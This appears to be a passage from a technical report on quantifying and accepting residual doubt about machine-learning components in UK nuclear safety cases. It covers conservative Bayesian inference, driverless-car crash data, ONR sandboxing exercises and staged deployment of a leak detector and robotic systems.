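#### How a clean record reduces the doubt

A detector that has caught some leaks can't be one that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a detector that misses enough leaks to matter but still had a fair chance of catching every leak so far. If it has caught all of 100 leaks, that worst case is a miss rate of about 1.5%.

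Imagine 1,000 detectors, of which 900 miss exactly 0.5% of leaks and 100 miss 1.5%. About 545 of the better ones would catch 100 leaks in a row, and so would about 22 of the worse ones. The average miss rate among these survivors is

(545 × 0.5% + 22 × 1.5%) ÷ 567 = 0.54%

If the assessor could instead be 90% confident that the detector had no faults and would never miss a leak, all 900 of the better detectors would survive. The worst-case average would then be only about 0.04%.

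| Leaks caught without a miss | Worst-case expected miss rate, given 90% belief that it is at most 1 in 200 | Worst-case expected miss rate, given 90% belief that the detector never misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.45% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.21% | 0.71% |
| 10 | 0.87% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.54% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.50% | 0.004% |

The middle column can never fall below 0.5%, however many leaks the detector catches, because the worst prior gives no probability to anything better.

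If an assessor starts from the belief in a miss rate of 1 in 200, eight leaks are enough to bring the expected miss rate below 1 in 100. That would take 80 reactor-years, instead of 2,990 for 299 leaks. The expected miss rate is the chance that the detector misses the next leak, which an engineer needs for a fault tree, whereas the 299 leaks support an upper limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence. The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated, so an assessor who wants the chance that the detector catches all of the next 20 leaks has to repeat the calculation.

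### Which belief can a learned component support?

Most of the saving comes from the 90%, so the licensee has to say where that figure came from.

Believing that a system has no faults makes sense for the low-pressure alarm but not for the leak detector, which its licensee expects to miss some leaks. Bishop and colleagues thought in 2011 that experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a simple system has no faults than a belief that a complex system fails extremely rarely.

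A 90% belief that the miss rate is at most 1 in 200 is possible in principle, but hard to earn:

- **From realistic tests.** The detector would have to catch 460 leaks without a miss, which is more than the 299 that the method was supposed to save.
- **From the supplier's record.** Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion of a development method. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier detectors, all known to miss no more than 1 in 200. They would also have to be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity.
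- **From simulation.** The supplier can run as many simulated leaks as it likes, but if an assessor is only 80% confident that the simulator is realistic, those runs can't justify a belief much above 80%.

Reducing the belief from 90% to 80% raises the expected miss rate after ten leaks from 0.87% to 1.3%. The licensee would then need 17 leaks, or 170 reactor-years, to get below 1%. If the five real leaks in its records helped to persuade the assessor of the 90%, the licensee also can't count them again as leaks caught.

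Even 90% confidence may be too high for a new kind of system. Bishop and colleagues (2022) note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive verification. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further cases where an assessment made before operation proved badly wrong. These are memorable failures rather than a fair sample, so they don't show how often such assessments are wrong.

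For the leak detector, conservative Bayesian inference is probably most useful for showing how much a claim depends on judgement. If the result is acceptable at 90% but not at 80%, the assessor knows that the argument should be about the simulator.

### Extending use in stages

A licensee may not need to prove a lifetime failure rate before operation starts. It could instead show that the system is likely to run for a limited period without failure, then use failure-free operation in that period to help justify a longer one. Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2022 how quickly such a programme can safely grow.

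The simplest version starts from a degree of belief that the system has no dangerous faults. If that belief is 82%, a failure-free period supports 95% confidence that the next period of equal length will also be failure-free. If it is 92%, the same confidence extends to a period five times as long.

Suppose a survey robot has a simple device that stops it before it hits anything, and an assessor is 82% confident that the device has no faults. After 100 surveys in which the device worked every time it was needed, the assessor can be 95% confident that it will work on a similar number of future occasions. The initial confidence is in the conventional device, not the robot's learned navigation. Bishop and colleagues expect such confidence that a system has no faults to be plausible mainly for simple safety monitors.

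The periods in this calculation are amounts of operation, not calendar time. If robots enter service at a steady rate, they carry out more surveys each year. If the first year would have justified five more years with a fixed number of robots, it justifies only about 17 more months when the number grows this way.

The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same, or that the licensee can show that any change did not reduce safety. A single failure invalidates the argument, because a system that has failed cannot be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues think the approach works best for small numbers of machines doing well-understood jobs in protected environments, where operators avoid changing critical functions. Many nuclear robots fit that description better than cars on public roads do.

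### What driverless cars can teach

Driverless cars have by far the most operating experience of the safety-related uses of machine learning discussed here. The US company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to such cars. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) puts the current rate at more than 4 million miles a week.

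| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. The figures for human drivers are harder to establish. Regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for this. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

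The injury comparison is based on about 180 Waymo crashes, against more than 1,000 expected from human drivers, so chance can't explain the difference. The gap is also large for serious injuries and deaths, with about 3 crashes against about 58 expected.

Deaths alone are much harder to assess. US drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, and Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that showing cars match this rate, with 95% confidence, takes 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is close to that distance, but its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the cars don't change, but Bishop and colleagues describe frequent upgrades as normal for such cars. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would have to run the same software for about 16 months to cover that distance. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the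 cars were 100 times safer than the target would need only 69 million miles, or about four months.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against 169 expected. Conditions also matter, since human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A single figure for a pool of nuclear plants could conceal differences just as large.

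Little of this evidence transfers to the leak detector. Cars drive in traffic every day, but the detector might operate for ten years before a leak occurs. Most crashes are obvious, whereas a missed leak looks the same as no leak. Car companies can compare their results with the records of millions of human drivers, but no similar benchmark exists for detecting coolant leaks. The low crash rate is also a result for the whole vehicle, including its sensors and safety monitors, so it doesn't give a failure rate for any learned component inside it.

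The reporting arrangement would transfer more easily. Regulators could require plants to report every failure of a learned component, the number of demands it had faced, and its software version. This would produce useful figures soonest for equipment that works every day. If 50 robots each carried out 200 surveys a year with the same software, one year without a collision would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the collision rate is no more than 3 in 10,000 surveys. This assumes that the robots work in similar conditions and that staff report every collision.

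## Deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable

Trials and years of operation will reduce an assessor's doubt about the leak detector but never remove it. The licensee and ONR still have to decide whether the plant is safer with the detector. They need to quantify the remaining doubt, include it in the risk figure, and compare the result with the risk of continuing without the detector.

### How doubt enters the risk figure

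Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a worst-case formula for an assessor with doubt *x* that the pfd is at most *y*. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived it by averaging a pfd of *y* if the claim is true and certain failure if it is false:

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For the leak detector, with 90% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.5%, 10 of the 10.45 percentage points come from the 10% doubt. Claiming a miss rate ten times lower, 0.05%, at the same confidence would only reduce the total to 10.05%, while halving the doubt would reduce it to about 5.5%. For a new system, then, finding out whether the claim is wrong is usually a better use of effort than making the claim stronger.

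To support a miss rate of 1%, the assessor would have to be about 99.5% confident in the 0.5% claim. That leaves half a percentage point of doubt to cover all possible mistakes, including an unrealistic test loop, wrong labels and a kind of leak that nobody thought of. Even an assessor who believed the detector never misses would need to be 99% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "unforgiving". They doubt that real experts would express the confidence that very strong claims require, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

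### Why the bound is pessimistic

The formula leaves out the assessor's reasons for being confident. An assessor who is 90% confident partly because they saw the detector catch leaks on a test loop knows that it doesn't miss every leak, at least on that loop. The formula also treats any false claim as if the detector missed every leak, although a detector claimed to miss no more than 0.5% of leaks might miss only 0.6%.

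One way to relax the bound is to assume a shape for the assessor's beliefs. Bloomfield and colleagues used a log-normal curve, which has a long tail towards higher failure rates. In one of their examples the most likely pfd is 0.3%, but the curve is so broad that the average is 1% and the chance that the true pfd is below 1% is only 67%. With the same 67% confidence, the worst-case formula would give a pfd of about 34%.

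The difference between 1% and 34% comes entirely from the tail. The log-normal curve in that example gives a probability of less than one in a million that the system fails on more than half of its demands. That figure is hard to defend for the leak detector, because the classifier may have learned only to tell simulated signals from real ones. An assessor may think this unlikely but could hardly put its probability as low as one in a million.

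Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its pfd was 1 in 100 or better, but their beliefs implied an average pfd of 1 in 100, at the edge of the band they had chosen. Assessors already allow for this informally by granting the reliability band below the one the evidence supports. For claims that rest mainly on following a good process, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a discount of at least two bands, or a factor of 100, which would leave nothing of a claim of 1 miss in 100.

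Since the licensing of Sizewell B, some experts have wanted a separate legal test for confidence. A study group on computers in nuclear safety discussed adding "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) to the ALARP test. Under ACARP, a licensee might have to pay for further analysis that would reduce doubt, even if it changed nothing in the plant. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had taken up the suggestion. They also said it was unclear how confident the regulators had needed to be before accepting Sizewell B's protection system.

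#### Fallback claims

A safer way to relax the bound is to find evidence of how bad the system could be if the main claim is wrong. Bishop and colleagues replace the worst case of certain failure with a limit, *q*:

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × *q*

Suppose the assessor is still 90% confident that the leak detector misses at most 0.5% of leaks, but is also certain that it misses at most 5%. The table shows how this certainty changes the worst-case expected miss rate.

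| Leaks caught without a miss | No limit | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.45% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 1.21% | 0.86% |
| 10 | 0.87% | 0.79% |
| 100 | 0.54% | 0.54% |

The fallback makes an enormous difference at first but none by the hundredth leak, because by then the detector's record has ruled out a failure rate as high as 5%. If a detector faces only one leak in ten years, though, the fallback will still matter greatly when the plant closes.

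The assessor cannot be certain of the 5% limit. If the assessor is 90% confident in the 0.5% limit, 99% confident in the 5% limit, and has no limit for the last 1%, the result is 0.45% + 0.45% + 1%, or 1.9%, more than half of which comes from the last 1% of doubt.

A conventional alarm gives a firmer fallback because it does not depend on the model. If the alarm catches 90% of leaks, the pair misses only 10% even when the detector is useless. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the detector misses at most 0.5% of the leaks that get past the alarm. If we assume the detector misses all of them in the remaining 10% of cases, the worst-case figure for the pair is 10% of 10.45%, or about 1.05%. This is almost what the licensee wanted to claim for the detector alone. The alarm's 90% is also uncertain, but engineers can check it against a specification. The calculation also requires the crew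 to respond to the alarm as promptly as they did before the detector was installed.

### Doubt as a permanent condition

The problem of remaining doubt is much older than machine learning. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, argue that it affects any claim of extreme safety, because nobody can collect enough operating evidence before the system goes into service. In early operation, a reasonable person's estimate of the risk should be much higher than the figure regulators formally accept, and it depends heavily on the chance that the accepted claim is wrong. The estimate falls if the system runs without accidents or other surprises.

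In an earlier paper, the same three researchers considered a system with a claimed accident probability of 1 in a billion per demand. For someone who is 99% confident in the claim and certain that the true probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the expected probability is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claim. Accident-free operation reduces such doubt slowly; someone who is 80% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free missions to believe the probability is 1 in 10,000.

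Bishop and colleagues think their argument gives a sounder basis to what regulators already do, which is to allow early operation of such systems under close watch. They don't conclude that regulators should stop approving them. The argument also explains why regulators like to see evidence for weaker claims. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that such evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but he thinks regulators are right to want it because the main claim may be wrong.

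They advise acknowledging the doubt openly, monitoring new systems strictly, and putting only a small number into service at first. Strigini (2023) also wants researchers to study the history of safety claims to learn how much to doubt each kind. His group has since planned a report on airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue when an approved aircraft is found to have an unsafe condition. Such a history would replace the invented 90% in these examples with a measured figure. No comparable record exists for learned components in nuclear plants, so an assessor would have to borrow a figure from other technologies and probably make it more pessimistic.

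The advice also relies on operation producing information, but operating the leak detector would produce it very slowly. Strict monitoring would have to include a search for undetected leaks.

### Weighing a known risk against an uncertain one

An uncertain risk can still be worth taking if it replaces a larger one. Suppose technicians process radioactive material by hand in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. Their collective dose (the sum of their individual doses) is 20 person-millisieverts a year. If the glovebox is breached, people nearby and the cleanup crew receive a collective dose of 500 person-millisieverts. A robot arm controlled by a machine learning component would remove most of the routine dose, but it might strike the wall and cause a breach.

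The supplier claims a 0.5% chance of a breach each year, and the assessor has 10% doubt about this claim. If the claim is false, the worst assumption is a breach every year, after which staff would stop the work. Two conventional measures to consider are an arm that technicians steer from another room and a stronger enclosure that would contain 99% of the blows the arm could strike.

| Option | Routine dose | Expected total if the claims are true | Expected total allowing for doubt |
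|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Remotely steered arm | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Learned control, existing glovebox | 1 | 3.5 | 53 |
| Learned control, stronger enclosure | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All doses are in person-millisieverts a year. The example assumes that the chance of a breach is well established, at 0.2% for work by hand and 0.5% for the steered arm.

Learned control in the existing glovebox beats both conventional options on the supplier's figures, but it is the worst of the four options once the doubt is included. A licensee would need 96.5% confidence in the claim for learned control to match work by hand, and about 99.4% for it to match the steered arm. Comparing the new system only with present practice therefore sets too low a standard. ONR made a similar point about comparing AI with traditional technologies when it announced the results of its first trial exercise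 in 2023.

The stronger enclosure changes the answer because it works however badly the model performs. But it would also reduce the steered arm's total to about 4 person-millisieverts a year. The learned component would then save about 2.5 person-millisieverts a year, and an ALARP argument has to weigh that saving against the component's cost and complexity.

Adding up expected doses does not account for the fact that a breach may expose people who gained nothing from the robot, or that a few large doses are not equivalent to many small ones. The licensee must also meet legal dose limits, whatever the average dose. The sum is still useful for identifying the assumption that determines the decision, which here is the strength of the enclosure.

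#### When waiting costs more than it saves

ONR expects a licensee to consider risk over the whole life of the plant. It accepts that a new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty, provided the risk stays tolerable and ALARP throughout. It suggests extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation.

If the plant still works by hand, a two-year delay to study the robot in its stronger enclosure would forgo a benefit of about 39 person-millisieverts. The study could remove at most 0.5 person-millisieverts a year of worst-case risk, so the delay would do more harm than good. In the existing glovebox, each year of delay forgoes a benefit of at most 17.5 person-millisieverts, while going ahead could result in a dose 32 person-millisieverts higher than working by hand. It therefore makes sense there to wait, or to install the steered arm in the meantime.

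Uncertainty should therefore count most heavily against a learned component when nothing conventional limits the harm, when a simpler option brings most of the benefit, or when a mistake would be hard to reverse. If waste is sent to the wrong store, for example, someone may have to dig it out years later. Delay does more harm when people are already being exposed to a hazard. The leak detector is less urgent than the robot because nobody receives a dose while it runs in shadow mode, though the plant may find some leaks later than it would have with the detector in use.

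### Two trial safety cases

British regulators have twice tested how such arguments might work by writing mock safety cases with licensees, a process they call regulatory sandboxing. Both exercises consisted of discussions about proposed systems. Neither produced a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

#### The 2023 pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the pilot, which they believed was the first of its kind in the nuclear industry worldwide. One application used AI to help decide which structural components to inspect, either as an adviser that could only add inspections or as a supervisor that could also cancel them. The other was a robotic glovebox like the one above, which either worked by itself or was steered by a person while an AI system prevented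 collisions.

The group did not think it possible to put a reliability figure on the AI component, and felt that trying to might "drive the wrong behaviours". It noted that earlier attempts to assign such a component a standard safety rating had failed. It was unsure whether anyone could say how cautious the AI's output was, because that output mixes uncertainty in the plant with uncertainty in the model. ONR thought machine learning would be difficult to use as a primary argument for structures of the highest safety significance, though it might show how much caution existing safety margins contain.

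A fault tree requires a failure probability for the component even if assessors refuse to give one. Leaving it out amounts to assuming either that the component always fails or that it never does. Assuming that it always fails is defensible, and most of the group's suggestions tend towards this assumption. For the autonomous glovebox, the main engineering change they identified was containment that could withstand any force the faulty arm might exert. They also wanted conventional protection against failed cameras and lighting, because it would be hard to train the AI to recognise those failures.

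The evidence was also limited in other areas. The group saw a possible gap in good practice for maintaining and testing AI systems, and thought licensees should assume that existing training data is inadequate whenever a system moves to a new phase of operation. However, it thought operating hours on industrial robots could support modest reliability claims.

#### The 2026 exercise

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month project that ended in March 2026 and looked at more detailed proposals. All of them used fixed models to interpret images, and two included numerical targets.

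In the first, a model sorts radiographs of welds into "cleared" and "with defects". A second model decides which defects need action. A radiographer reviews every defect marked for action but only a sample of the cleared images. The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard.

Sampling would catch few of the model's misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 radiographs show actionable defects and the model finds 18. A radiographer who checks a random 5% of the cleared images has only about a 10% chance of seeing either of the two it missed. Raising that chance to 95% would mean checking about 78% of the cleared images, which would remove most of the saving in the radiographer's work. The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images with defects. An assessor would have to ask how such a test could show that the system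 recognises a sound weld.

Another model estimates how runny waste sludge is from the shape of its falling drops, so that an operator can decide how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target is a correct estimate for at least two of every three drops. If each estimate independently had an 80% chance of being correct, about 90% of sets of three would meet the target. However, a dirty lens would spoil all three estimates at once. The target also includes no confidence level. Nobody had yet built the training data, which will probably come from a test rig that drops materials of known properties.

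The third proposal is to sort intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. A model identifies particular items visually, and a conventional gamma detector checks their radioactivity. People sorting by hand have made no errors, and the aim is to sort faster without introducing any. The model's detection performance was about 80%. If that means the model misses one item in five, checking only the items it identifies won't catch the rest, and the detector would have to check the whole waste stream.

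ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. This finding is weak, and ONR added that meeting the safety requirements would depend on the detailed design. In some of the proposals, machine learning played only a minor part, and other steps partly made up for its failures. ONR also acknowledged that real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives is often scarce, and that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point.

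ONR plans to review the project after a year. The review would be most useful if ONR published whether any of the systems met its target on data from a working site.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise on a system more like the leak detector. Participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency project developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a power plant in real time.

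### Arguments over faster approval

The exercises took place under political pressure to speed up nuclear projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government set up, criticised "a culture of risk aversion irrespective of cost" in the sector. Its final report recommended a programme to increase the use of digital technology, including AI. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026.

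Advocates of wider use can argue that present practice also carries risk, though nobody has to justify it afresh. In the 2023 weld trial, even the best inspector missed far more flaws than the model did. Old waste facilities stay hazardous until someone empties them, so quicker sorting reduces risk as well as cost. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Britain's old nuclear sites, estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million. Regulators may keep the more dangerous option in place if they demand more evidence for a model than they had for the people it replaces.

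Critics of faster approval can answer that different people make different mistakes, while a fixed model repeats the same mistake at every site that uses it. They can also point out that the weld proposal saves time by removing a safeguard, since a radiographer would no longer look at most of the images. Research commissioned by ONR has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. A successful workshop doesn't change that, especially when the regulators running it also have a duty to help the industry grow.

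Much of this disagreement would disappear if each proposal stated how much of its benefit remains with the conventional checks in place. Waste sorting could keep most of its benefit if a gamma detector checks every item automatically, so the advocates have the better case there. For weld radiographs, the remaining benefit depends on the size of the sample. The critics are right about a leak detector with a claim of 1 in 100 and no backup, because the evidence can't support the claim and the plant has other ways to find leaks.

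#### The American approach

ONR argues that Britain's approach, in which the law sets goals and licensees choose how to meet them, suits AI better than detailed rules, which take time to update. The United States relies more on such rules. In 2024 the NRC published a contractor's assessment of where its regulatory guides might not fit AI, for example because they were written on the assumption that a person carries out a task.

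Gaps of that kind can delay a safe proposal or fail to cover an unsafe one, but a regulator can list and fill them. The equivalent gap in Britain is less visible. No rule prevents the use of the leak detector, but the licensee has no accepted method for justifying it. Rewriting the rules would not solve the technical problem, which is similar in both countries. Their regulators jointly wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet quantify an AI component's failure probability within a system.

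### Widening the role in stages

Both British exercises favoured phased deployment, in which a system starts with little authority and gains more as evidence accumulates. In the 2023 pilot, the inspection system would begin in an advisory role on equipment with no safety significance and might later move to a supervisory one. The 2026 exercise recommended starting with stricter controls, which operators could relax where experience showed they were unnecessary. Bloomfield and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2007, with a provisional reliability rating that rises after a period of operation and an analysis that includes the extra risk during that period.

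For the leak detector, the stages might look like this:

| Role | Evidence needed to enter it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, with the output hidden | A fixed version, with input limits and tests on simulated leaks | Nothing, since nobody relies on it |
| An extra warning, with no safety claim | Few enough false warnings in shadow running, and drills showing that crews still respond promptly to the old alarms | Crews starting to wait for the detector, or to ignore it |
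| A claim of 1 miss in 10 for leaks that the alarm misses | 29 such leaks caught out of 29 on a test loop, a search for shared failures, and drills with wrong outputs | Retraining, new sensors, a changed alarm setting, or more misses than the claim allows |
| A claim of 1 miss in 100 without the alarm | 299 realistic leaks caught out of 299, and very little doubt about the test loop | Any miss, until someone explains it |

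The licensee may never have good reason to go beyond the third stage, which already supports a figure of about 1% for the pair.

A system should not be promoted only because time has passed. If leaks occur once every ten years on average, there is an 82% chance that two years will pass without one, and a detector that never works would miss nothing in that time. The weld model might likewise examine thousands of images but few serious defects. If 1 radiograph in 200 shows a serious defect, it would take about 5,800 images to collect the 29 defects needed to support the 90% target.

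Evidence from one stage may also be a poor guide to the next. While the inspection system is an adviser, people still inspect the components it would have skipped, so they can find its mistakes. Once it becomes a supervisor, those inspections stop. A licensee could keep inspecting a random share of the skipped components, and should set that share before promoting the system, when there is less pressure to make it zero.

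Reversal rules need the same care, because the significance of a single miss depends on the claim. A detector that really misses 1 leak in 10 has a 27% chance of missing at least one of the first three, so one miss would be a reason to investigate the detector but not to withdraw it. It has only about a 3% chance of missing two of the three, so it would be sensible to suspend the claim at that point. If the licensee sets these limits only after a miss, it will be tempted to explain the miss away.

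A licensee can reverse a promotion only if the old arrangements still exist. If it has removed the humidity alarm, stopped the patrols and let its radiographers retire, it will have to keep using the model or stop work. In its 2026 report, ONR warns that reliance on AI could erode staff skills over the long term, and asks licensees to design enough flexibility into their systems to adjust controls later. For each promotion, the licensee could list in the safety case the people and equipment needed to reverse it, and state how long the plant will keep them. The cost of keeping them belongs in the ALARP comparison, even though it makes the learned component look less attractive.
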